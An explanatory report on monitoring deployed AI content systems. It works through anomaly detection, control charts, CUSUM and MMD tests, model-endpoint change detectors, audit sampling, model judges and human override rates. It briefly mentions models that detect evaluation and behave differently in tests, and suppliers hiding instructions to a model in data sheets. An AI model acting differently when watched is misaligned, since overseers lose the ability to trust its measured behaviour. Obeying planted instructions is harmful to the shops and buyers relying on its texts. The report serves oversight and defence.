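# Monitoring deployed AI content systems: anomalies, performance drops and human override rates

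## The systems, the three signals and the people who can overrule them

An AI content system writes, edits, summarises, ranks or removes content that people see. Online shops use such systems to describe their goods, and social media platforms use them to take down posts that break the rules. One system can produce more in a day than its operator's staff can read, so the operator has to judge most of the work without reading it. Three signals help: unexpected changes in the content, drops in measured performance, and how often people overrule the system.

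People's role depends on the kind of system. A writing system drafts or updates texts, and editors read some of them. A removal system scores posts against a platform's rules and either deletes them or passes them to a moderator. An agent carries out a task with several steps, such as finding and rewriting outdated help pages, and asks a person for approval before it changes anything the public can see. The approver sees the proposed change but may see little of the steps that led to it.

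A service might publish 10,000 short product texts a day for online shops. A language model writes each text from the supplier's data sheet. Software picks out some, say 500, for editors, who can accept, change or withdraw each one. The other 9,500 go out unread. If the model gives a 1.2-litre kettle a capacity of 1.7 litres, the text reads as smoothly as a correct one. Someone would have to compare it with the data sheet or buy the kettle to notice the mistake.

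### Why testing before launch is not enough

The operator would normally test the model on a set of data sheets before launch. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such tests as valuable but limited, because most take place in controlled settings that leave out much of what happens in real use.

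The most obvious changes are in the inputs. A supplier may switch from litres to fluid ounces, or the shops may start selling insurance, so the model receives material that no test contained. The system also changes when the operator edits the prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with each request) or the model's vendor releases a new version. Participants in NIST's workshops said that rapid vendor releases make monitoring difficult. Engineers use the term "drift" for a gradual change in inputs, outputs or accuracy after launch.

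Mistakes can also arise by chance. A language model usually picks each next word partly at random, so the same data sheet can yield a correct text one day and a wrong one the next. A clean test result therefore proves little about rare mistakes. Suppose the model gets 1 text in 5,000 badly wrong. A test of 1,000 texts will contain no such mistake with probability (1 − 1/5,000)^1,000, or about 82 per cent, but at that rate the service will publish two of them on an average day.

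Rao and colleagues also mention that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests than in use.

### What each signal measures

An anomaly is a departure from the baseline, the record of normal behaviour, that is larger than chance would often produce. If the product texts average 60 words for months and one morning's batch averages 85, something has changed. The change may be harmless, for example if a shop has added cameras, which need longer descriptions than kettles. Software can check all 10,000 texts this way because the check requires no judgement about whether any text is right.

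Measuring performance requires judging whether outputs are correct. The operator can estimate the error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong by a stated standard, by carefully checking a random sample. If checkers find 12 wrong texts among 400, the estimate is 3 per cent, or about 300 wrong texts a day for a system that produces 10,000. Checkers need reliable answers to compare the outputs with, but Rao and colleagues report that after launch these often arrive late, cost too much or do not exist. For example, checkers can easily verify a product's capacity in litres, but not the claim that it is "ideal for small kitchens".

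An override occurs when a person rejects, changes or reverses what the system produced or decided. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of items that people had the chance to override. If a system produces 10,000 texts and editors review 500 of them, changing or withdrawing 40, the override rate is 8 per cent. Dividing by all 10,000 would give 0.4 per cent, but this would count the 9,500 texts that no editor saw as accepted.

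The override rate is easy to compute because the editors' clicks already record it. But it depends on both how many texts are wrong and how many of those the editors notice and act on. If it falls from 8 to 4 per cent, the model may have improved, or the editors may have stopped reading closely.

### One text from output to override

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a loop. People monitor a system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene, and the result feeds back into what they monitor next. The kettle text is an example of this loop.

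The model writes the text, and the service logs it with the data sheet, the time, and the versions of the model and the prompt. Software then compares the numbers in the text with those in the data sheet, finds a mismatch and adds it to the day's count. Normally 1 text in 200 has a mismatch, but today 1 in 50 does. That exceeds a limit the operator had set and triggers an alert, which is an automatic message or action. Here the alert holds back the mismatched texts and puts them in the review queue, where they wait for a person to check them. An editor opens the kettle text, sees the two capacities side by side, decides that the error would mislead a buyer and corrects the figure, which the service logs as an override.

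The same alert could have been a false alarm. For example, a supplier who starts writing "1,2" with a comma would cause many mismatches without making any texts wrong.

Any link in this chain can fail. If the model runs on a vendor's servers and the review queue runs in a separate tool, nobody may be able to trace the editor's correction to the prompt version that caused the mistake. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring. They also report a participant's remark that organisations may have no clear plan for handling the anomalies they detect.

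Correcting the kettle text doesn't prevent the same error in the next one. Gaube and colleagues call the editor's work real-time oversight and distinguish it from systemic oversight, in which developers look at many outputs together and repair the system itself. (They add a compliance layer, whose staff enforce law and contracts.) In the example, an engineer would trace the mismatches to Monday's prompt change and undo it. For that to happen, the editors' corrections have to reach the engineer. If editors fix the same mistake forty times a day without reporting it, the system goes on producing it in texts they never see.

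### Before publication, afterwards or on appeal

The timing of an override determines who has already seen the error. When editors approve texts before publication, nobody outside the organisation sees the errors they catch. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats oversight of a running system as potentially the most consequential kind, since a person can still step in before an output takes effect. But at 30 seconds a text, approving all 10,000 would take 83 hours a day, more than ten editors could do working eight hours each without a pause.

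Correcting texts after publication takes less work, because editors can concentrate on those that a check or a complaint has flagged. But some shoppers will have read the wrong capacity by then, so the delay before correction matters as well as the number of corrections.

Reversal on appeal depends on someone outside the organisation. When a user contests the removal of a post, a person or another system reviews the decision. The reversal rate is the share of contested decisions that are undone. It is in effect an override rate that the operator measures after the fact, but it leaves out decisions that nobody contests. Users have a reason to appeal when they lose a post, while a shopper who receives the wrong kettle is more likely to return it than to appeal.

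### Why a person may let an error through

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence against it. The EDPS says it can arise because the output reaches the person first and frames the choice, and because people tend to trust a system that seems more expert than they are. It cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested classifications from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy dropped significantly, and experienced radiologists were also susceptible. Explanations do not reliably help. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations led to worse choices when they came with limited but easily readable explanations.

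Both experiments studied medical specialists judging individual cases, which is quite different from an editor reviewing 500 product texts. It is hard to guess whether the bias would be stronger or weaker in the editor. The editor's task is simpler, but the editor also has less time for each text and less at stake in each one, and the EDPS cites research, mainly from aviation, suggesting that time pressure can make the bias worse.

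A process is effectively automated if people accept its outputs mainly because a machine produced them. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. It also warns against several related assumptions about the technology (that a system will hand difficult cases to a person), the interaction (that the person has the authority and the tools to disagree) and human behaviour (that the person knows what to do and wants to do it).

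Some of its examples have little to do with bias. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups, and advisers were formally allowed to change the result. But they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Such an office would have a low override rate however bad the algorithm was. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, many employees worked under targets that rewarded volume and passed notices along without proper review. Social media moderators may have only seconds to judge a post that software has flagged.

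The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Applied to the product-text service, they are fairly concrete:

- The editor needs a way to intervene, such as a working button for withdrawing a text.
- The editor needs the relevant information, which here means the data sheet on the same screen.
- The editor needs real authority to overrule the system without fear of the consequences.
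- The editor's aims have to fit the job, which is doubtful if the service pays by the number of texts processed.

Gaube and colleagues warn that making overseers responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so creates an illusion of control. They also point out that human oversight can add errors. If an editor "corrects" a capacity that was already right, a simple count of overrides would include this false override along with the useful ones.

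### Who asks for monitoring

NIST report AI 800-4, published in March 2026, draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It lists difficulties but sets no requirements. Rao and colleagues define monitoring broadly, as any measurement, possibly continuous, of an AI system and the components it directly interacts with, once the system is at least partly in operation. They divide monitoring into six categories, and the table adds examples from the product-text service.

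| Category | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do the texts match the data sheets? |
| Operational | Does the infrastructure deliver a consistent service? | Do all 10,000 texts arrive on time? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | How often do editors change a text? |
| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Can a supplier hide instructions to the model in a data sheet? |
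| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and other rules? | Do the texts include the safety warnings that the law requires? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Do thousands of similar texts make products harder to compare? |

Anomalies and performance drops belong mainly under functionality, and the override rate belongs under human factors. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues suggest may mean that researchers have neglected the subject.

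The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes monitoring a legal requirement and puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. *Article 14* (European Commission, consolidated text as of July 2026) requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance, to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that responsibility for this is divided unevenly between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Deployers usually decide how many items a reviewer must get through in an hour.

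Article 72, on post-market monitoring, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect, document and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, following a written plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template for that plan.

Neither duty has taken practical effect yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products. These dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. One reason for the postponement was that technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by its October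 2026 update.

Many content systems will stay outside these rules even after 2027. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview puts most AI systems at limited or no risk, and its high-risk examples come from fields such as critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit and biometrics. They do not include writing product descriptions or removing abusive posts. The use matters more than the technique. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model that ranks job applicants is high-risk. The same model could also be used to write product descriptions. The paper adds that a firm building on another company's model may struggle to get the technical information it needs for compliance, and that this weakens oversight by whoever uses the finished system.

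Some content systems fall under other rules. The AI Act's separate transparency duties began to apply in August 2026, the EU's Digital Services Act covers removal decisions by online platforms, and banks have their own guidance on tracking overrides. The product-text service would monitor its three signals mainly because the shops paying for the texts want them to be correct.

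## Detecting unexpected changes in content

An operator can detect changes to a published page exactly, without statistics. Suppose an agent maintains a shop's 2,000 help pages. Every night, software saves a copy of each page and computes its hash, a short string that is practically certain to differ if even one character of the page has changed. If tonight's hash differs from last night's, the software lists the words added and removed, then looks for a matching entry in the change log, the record of who or what edited the page, when and why. A change is an anomaly if it has no entry or if it doesn't fit the logged reason, for example if a page has lost its refund deadline and the logged reason is "fixed spelling".

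Software that compares page hashes every night has to ignore parts that change on every visit, such as dates and adverts, or every page would raise an alert. It also misses pages that become wrong without changing. If a shop shortens its refund period and nobody edits the page, the hashes will still match.

New text has no earlier version to compare it with. The operator could send the model the same data sheet every day and compare the results, but even an unchanged model can give different answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and also measured how often the same version disagreed with itself when asked again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives those rates as 2.8 and 7.0 per cent. An operator who didn't know this could mistake disagreement at these rates for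 a new model.

The operator has to monitor a stream of new texts statistically by choosing something to measure, recording its normal values, comparing each day's texts with those values and setting a limit beyond which an alert goes off.

### Choosing features and building a baseline

A feature is a property that software can measure in every text. The product-text service might use these:

| Feature | How software measures it | What a change could mean |
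|---|---|---|
| Length | Words per text | The vendor has released a wordier model |
| Topic mix | Share of texts in each product category | A shop has started selling insurance |
| Banned or new claims | Word lists, or a second model that answers a yes/no question about each text | A prompt edit has removed a restriction |
| Refusals | Share of requests that the model declines | The vendor has tightened its safety rules |
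| Sentiment | A score from negative to positive | The texts have become more like advertising |
| Embedding | A list of perhaps several hundred numbers that represents a text's meaning | Something has changed that nobody thought to list |

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a paper on failures that monitoring misses, recommends tracking output length and similarity to baseline outputs. Ordinary error alarms don't go off when a model's style or behaviour changes, because the requests still succeed.

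Measuring the inputs also helps. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several places where drift can begin: the prompts, the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools, user feedback and the rules on refusals. If the data sheets became longer on the same day as the texts, the engineer should probably check the supplier before the model.

The baseline comes from a period when the system worked acceptably, such as the past 60 days. The operator records each feature's average over that period and how much the feature varies from day to day. Operators have little agreed guidance on setting baselines. Rao and colleagues list baselines and thresholds as a gap in current practice, and some of their workshop participants said it was often unclear what to monitor.

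### A control chart for health claims

Suppose that 2 per cent of the 10,000 daily texts, or about 200, normally contain a health claim, such as "this kettle removes toxins". The operator wants to know when that number has changed by more than chance would explain.

A control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed for factories in the 1920s, plots the figure for each day between an upper and a lower limit. For a proportion, ELFT's *P Chart Formulas* (2017), a guide from a health trust in London, sets the limits three standard deviations from the average:

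limits = p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the normal proportion and n is the number of items that day. With p = 0.02 and n = 10,000, the standard deviation is 0.14 percentage points. The limits are therefore 1.58 and 2.42 per cent, or 158 and 242 texts. The health trust's example has about 95 items a day and an average of 67 per cent, so its limits are roughly 15 percentage points either side of that average. The product-text service can detect much smaller changes because it handles far more items a day.

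If a prompt edit raises the share to 3 per cent, the service will publish about 300 health claims that day. The count would stay within the limit on fewer than one in 2,000 such days, so the operator can expect an alert the next morning.

Limits of three standard deviations keep false alarms rare. When the process is stable, a day's figure falls outside them by chance about 0.27 per cent of the time. The average wait for a false alarm, called the average run length, is 1 divided by that probability, or about 370 days, as SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* explains.

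But the chart is poor at finding small changes. If the share rises to 2.1 per cent, the service publishes about 210 health claims a day, well below the limit of 242. The chance of an alert on any given day is then about 1 per cent, so the first alert comes after about 90 days on average.

### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, finds small lasting changes sooner because it carries each day's excess over to the next. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, give the formula for detecting a rise as:

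C(today) = max(0, C(yesterday) + x − (μ + K))

Here x is today's figure, μ is the normal average and K is an allowance that the operator sets at half the shift worth detecting. An alert goes off when C exceeds a limit H.

For a rise from 200 to 210 texts a day, the allowance is 5 texts. The standard deviation is 14 texts, so a limit of five standard deviations is 70. Each day the software adds the number of health claims to a running total, subtracts 205 and resets the total to zero if it is negative. If three days bring 212, 201 and 224 claims, the total goes to 7, then 3, then 22. While the underlying rate is unchanged, the total tends to fall by five a day and keeps returning to zero. After the rate rises to 2.1 per cent, the total tends to grow by five a day until it passes 70.

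Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay use an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund for the average number of days until an alert:

average run length ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

Δ is the actual shift minus the allowance K, and b is the limit plus 1.166, all measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation is 14 texts, so a rise of 10 texts is 0.714 standard deviations. K is half of that, 0.357, and the limit is 5, so b is 6.166. If nothing has changed, Δ is −0.357 and the formula gives 299 days between false alarms. After the rise, Δ is +0.357 and the average delay is 13.4 days.

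A daily limit can be compared fairly with CUSUM only if both produce false alarms at the same rate. A limit of about 238 texts, or 2.71 standard deviations above normal, would also produce a false alarm every 299 days on average. If the share of texts with health claims rises to 2.1 per cent, the daily count exceeds this limit on about 2.3 per cent of days, so the average delay is 44 days. The service would publish about 440 extra health claims before the alert, compared with about 130 under CUSUM.

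The operator can make either method faster by accepting more false alarms. The table applies the same calculation to three CUSUM limits.

| CUSUM limit (standard deviations) | Average days between false alarms | Average delay with CUSUM (days) | Average delay with a daily limit that gives as many false alarms (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 139 | 11 | 24 |
| 5 | 299 | 13 | 44 |
| 6 | 631 | 16 | 79 |

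SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a manual page for statistical software, recommends CUSUM mainly for shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. The jump to 3 per cent is a shift of 7 standard deviations, and the simple chart works at least as well for a shift that large.

The calculations assume that the operator knows the normal share exactly. A 30-day average would typically be off by about 0.026 percentage points. If it is too low by that much, the CUSUM chart will give a false alarm about every 90 days instead of every 300. The formula for the standard deviation also assumes that the texts are independent, but a shop might upload 300 vitamin products in one batch. Where that happens, the operator should use the observed day-to-day variation, which will be larger than 14 texts.

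### Comparing whole sets of texts

Someone has to think of health claims before either chart can track them. To detect changes that nobody anticipated, the operator can compare the embeddings of today's texts with those of a baseline set. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is one measure of the difference between two such sets. It uses a kernel, a function k that scores the similarity of two texts. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) describes a common rule for how quickly it should fall, which sets its width to the median distance between all pairs of texts. If x and x′ are different baseline texts and y and y′ are different texts from today, then

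MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If the average similarity is 0.60 within the baseline, 0.62 within today's texts and 0.55 between the two sets, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. It would be close to zero if the two sets came from the same source, because texts would then be about as similar between the sets as within them.

To check whether 0.12 is larger than chance would produce, the software pools the two sets, splits them at random into two new sets and recomputes MMD². It might do this 999 times. If only four of the random splits give 0.12 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

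This breadth gives MMD low sensitivity to any particular change. When health claims rise from 2 to 2.1 per cent, only one text in 1,000 changes type. MMD² is proportional to the square of that share, so its true value is a millionth of what it would be between a set consisting only of health-claim texts and a set with none. Chance variation in a sample of 10,000 texts is far larger. CUSUM can detect the same rise in two weeks because it tracks only health claims.

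### Detectors for changes in the model

Several studies have tested detectors that monitor the model itself by sending it fixed prompts at intervals. An operator who rents a model reaches it through an endpoint, an address to which software sends requests. The model behind the endpoint can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

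*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied MMD to this problem, with a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word). With 25 prompts, an average of ten answers to each and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent for changes such as hidden watermarks and quantisation, which stores a model less precisely to save money. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed detectably from those of the models Meta had released.

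*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method. Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every candidate, and some providers return the highest of these probabilities. The researchers send the single letter "x", request one token and record the logarithms of the returned probabilities. They do this for two sets of requests, average each candidate's values within each set, and measure how far apart the averages are.

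The method was tested on five open models and 58 altered versions of each, some changed by only one step of extra training. Each detector was scored on how reliably it rated altered models as more different than unaltered ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The new method scored 0.915, a repeated test of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878 and the MMD test scored 0.670. The uncertainty ranges of the two best methods overlap considerably, so the difference in their accuracy may be chance. But the new method is much cheaper. Hourly monitoring for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for MMD.

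The team then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for over four months. They compared each run of 24 responses with the previous 24, and flagged a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. Even this strict rule flagged 37 suspected changes. Nobody knows how many were false alarms. Of the providers the team contacted about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

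Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned token probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they therefore developed a method that needs only the tokens themselves. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time, and a small change to the model rarely alters that. For some prompts, however, two tokens are practically tied as the most likely, so either may appear. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that only one of them appears.

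With five such prompts and three answers to each, the method scored 0.9 on a similar set of altered models. The next-best method that uses only tokens scored 0.61 at about the same cost. In a 23-day trial on 53 commercial endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI's public change log confirmed one of them, a redirection of requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

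This method also trades delay against false alarms. If two tokens are tied, three requests to an unchanged model will all return the same token a quarter of the time, which looks just like a broken tie. Chauvin and colleagues averaged over several prompts and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, so confirming one took at least that long.

Neither method examines the product texts. A new supplier format or an edit to the operator's own prompt could double the number of health claims without changing the model's response to "x". The methods are more useful for diagnosis. If the texts change on the same day as the endpoint, the vendor is the likely cause.

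### A monitor that learns what to look for

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang et al., 2026) describes a monitor designed to avoid choosing between a narrow measure and a broad one. The monitor uses past texts to form a hypothesis about what has changed, then bets on the next text. In the simplest case, a language model generates the hypothesis as a yes/no question, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere.

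Suppose the monitor bets on whether each new review mentions the atmosphere, as 52 per cent of the baseline reviews do. If it stakes half its money, a review that mentions the atmosphere multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.52) = 1.24, and one that doesn't multiplies it by 1 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.52) = 0.74. If nothing has changed, the gains and losses cancel on average. If 88 per cent of new reviews mention the atmosphere, the money grows by an average of 18 per cent per review. The monitor receives a new unit of money with every review, in case the change has only just begun, and raises an alert when the total passes a limit. With a limit of 1,000, it takes an average of at least 1,000 reviews to produce a false alarm, provided the baseline set is large enough. The monitor can change its question at any time, as long as it does so before seeing the review it bets on.

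The researchers tested this on real restaurant reviews, arranged so that the share mentioning atmosphere rose from 52 to 88 per cent. The monitor that proposed its own questions detected the change faster than all the others except one given the exact difference between the two sets of embeddings, which was only slightly faster. The question-proposing monitor also beat a fixed monitor whose designers knew what would change and described it in a sample text, apparently because it is hard to write a text whose embedding points in the right direction.

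They then used notes from an AI scribe, a system that drafts clinical notes, at the University of California, San Francisco. The data included drafts and clinicians' edits from the 60 days before and after a known update in the rheumatology department. All the adaptive monitors detected the change substantially faster than the fixed ones. This time the monitors that used embeddings did best, because the update had changed the whole structure of the drafts. The question-based monitor was slower but more informative, showing that clinicians were restructuring notes or removing redundant material less often. Less careful reading could also have caused this fall, and Zhou and colleagues name automation bias as one possible cause of shifts in this kind of data, but many rheumatologists reported that the notes had improved.

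These were large changes, and the method would probably not do as well on rare content. Zhou and colleagues found that 30 baseline texts were enough to control false alarms. But 30 product texts would contain, on average, less than one health claim, which is too few to show reliably whether the normal share was 2 or 3 per cent.

### Seasons, many charts and moving baselines

Some real changes in content are unrelated to the system's quality. Suppose food supplements make up 5 per cent of the products and 30 per cent of their texts carry a health claim, compared with 0.5 per cent for everything else. Overall, about 2 per cent of texts carry a health claim. If shops double their range of supplements in January, that share will rise to about 3.3 per cent, although the model writes exactly as before. The operator can avoid the false alarm by charting each product category separately or comparing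 January with the previous January. For weekly patterns, it can compare Mondays with Mondays.

Each separate chart also adds its own false alarms. An operator that runs 100 CUSUM charts, each with a false alarm every 300 days, will get one about every three days. To return to one every 300 days overall, each chart would need a false alarm only once in 30,000 days. By the formula above, that raises the limit to about 11.4 standard deviations and the delay in detecting a rise to 2.1 per cent from 13 to 31 days. A simple daily limit would take about five years to detect the same rise. It therefore makes sense to chart a few features whose changes would matter and use the rest for diagnosis.

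The choice of baseline period matters most when change is slow. Many operators might prefer a moving baseline, such as the average of the past 30 days, because it adapts automatically to new products, but it also adapts to faults. If health claims rise steadily from 2 to 3 per cent over 200 days, each day's count will be only about eight texts above the moving average, or roughly half a standard deviation. An alert set at three standard deviations would go off about once in that time, and the operator would probably dismiss it as chance. A CUSUM chart with a fixed baseline of 2 per cent would raise an alert within about a month. The rule that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used on the 189 endpoints has the same weakness as the moving average, because it compares each day with the one before and so can find a sudden swap of models but not a gradual change.

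A fixed baseline eventually goes out of date and then triggers constant alerts. A reasonable compromise is to update it only after a person has found the reason for a change and accepted the change.

Comparing content with a baseline does not reveal errors that were there from the start. If 50 of the 200 daily health claims were unsupported at launch, the baseline includes them, and the chart will stay level as long as the service keeps publishing them. If an engineer then fixes the problem, the count will drop to about 150, below the lower limit of 158, and the chart will probably raise its first alert.

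## Measuring performance and deciding when people must review

A control chart can show that health claims have risen from 2 to 3 per cent without anyone checking whether the claims are true. But *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, notes that such a shift may not affect performance. To measure an error rate, the operator has to know which texts are right.

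The operator can measure the system's performance by having people check a sample of texts, waiting for outcomes such as returned goods, counting complaints, tracking what shoppers click on, or using a second model to evaluate the texts.

### Auditing a random sample

For an audit sample, the operator picks texts at random and has people check them carefully. Suppose 2 per cent of the product texts are normally wrong, and the operator wants to notice if that rate doubles. The sample needs about

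n = (a√(p(1 − p)) + b√(q(1 − q)))² / (q − p)²

texts, where p is the normal rate (0.02) and q is the rate worth detecting (0.04). Setting a to 1.645 allows a false alarm in 5 per cent of audits, in a one-sided test, which looks only for a rise. Setting b to 0.842 gives an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real doubling, which statisticians call the power of the test. The result is about 390 texts, and the alert goes off if 13 or more of them are wrong.

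The formula assumes that the normal rate is known. If the 2 per cent rate is an estimate from an earlier audit of the same size, each audit needs about 900 texts.

At three minutes a text, checking 390 texts takes nearly 20 hours, so the service might spread the work over a week, at 56 texts a day. If the error rate doubled at the start of that week, the service would publish about 1,400 extra wrong texts before the audit ended. Smaller changes take much larger samples to detect. A rise from 2 to 3 per cent takes about 1,400 texts, and a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent in a rare error, such as a missing safety warning, takes about 8,000.

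An operator can measure rare errors with a smaller sample by choosing suspicious items more often and giving them less weight in the estimate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, that estimates each day the share of views that went to content breaking a given rule. Posts with many views or a high risk score are more likely to enter the sample. If one post is ten times as likely to enter as another with the same number of views, it gets a tenth of the weight. At the same sample size, using risk scores raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the rule.

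This works because Pinterest knows every post's chance of selection and no post has a chance of zero. An operator can't do the same with texts that editors happen to review. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) illustrates the problem with a lender that may learn outcomes only for the loans it approved. The model's decisions then determine which of its mistakes the lender can discover.

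### Outcomes, complaints and clicks

Some errors come to light without anyone reviewing the content. For example, if an AI-written description overstates how much a kettle holds, some buyers will return it. But returns arrive weeks later, and people also return kettles for unrelated reasons, such as disliking the colour.

In medicine, a system's advice can change the outcome used to judge whether it was right. A correct warning may lead to treatment that prevents the predicted illness, which makes the warning look like a mistake. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) discusses this problem and a partial remedy by Coombs and colleagues, who used a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compared them with an imaging system's predictions. The extracted diagnoses can also be wrong, so someone has to check them.

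Complaints arrive sooner but come from an unrepresentative group. Rao and colleagues report that a participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore automatic surveys unless they were unhappy. On social media, some users want to see content that breaks the rules and so don't report it. At Pinterest, confirmed user reports correlated only weakly with the measured share of views going to violating content. A sudden rise in complaints is still worth investigating, but a low number is only weak evidence that the system is working well.

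Clicks are plentiful and immediate, but they measure a text's effect on readers rather than its accuracy. A false claim that a kettle "removes toxins" might well sell more kettles. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people start working towards it. An operator that tuned its prompts for clicks would risk this.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix separately assessed whether its AI-written explanations were useful and whether each one was acceptable. The explanations are short texts that tell members why a film might suit them. In a five-week experiment with tens of millions of members, those who saw the explanations watched more titles that were new to them than those who saw none, which is evidence that the explanations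 were useful. To assess whether each one was acceptable, Netflix used language models as judges and had people check the judges.

### Using a language model as a judge

A model judge receives the text, the source material and a written standard, and returns a verdict, often with a reason. At Netflix, separate judges apply three essential criteria. If an explanation fails any of them, the judge's reason goes back to the writing model, which can revise the explanation up to three times. If it still fails, the system drops it. Over 75 per cent of explanations passed.

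The share of texts that a judge marks as wrong is not the error rate, because the judge makes two kinds of mistake. Suppose it marks 80 per cent of wrong texts as wrong, but also 5 per cent of correct ones. If 2 per cent of the texts are really wrong, it will mark 0.80 × 2 + 0.05 × 98 = 6.5 per cent. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in medical screening in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the form that an operator needs:

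error rate = (m − f) / (s − f)

Here m is the share of all texts the judge marks as wrong, s is the share of wrong texts it marks as wrong, and f is the share of correct texts it marks as wrong. In the example, (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is the true rate. To estimate s and f, people must check a sample of texts the judge has also assessed.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in all three numbers. In the paper's simulations, a 95 per cent interval contained the true value about 95 per cent of the time, while intervals based on the judge's raw score almost never did.

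But when errors are rare, the correction can be less precise than a plain audit. If people check 400 correct texts to estimate f, the estimate of 5 per cent has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. Dividing by 0.75, as the formula requires, increases that to about 1.5. The estimated error rate of 2 per cent then has a margin of error of 2.8 points, even if the judge reads every text the service has produced. If the same people had audited 400 random texts instead, the margin would have been 1.4 points.

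Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats a human-only audit with the same number of human checks. By their formula, if 2 per cent of texts are wrong, a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong texts must be correct about 98 per cent of the time to beat the audit. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough for that task, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for an easier one. Stronger judges came closer, so newer models may be accurate enough.

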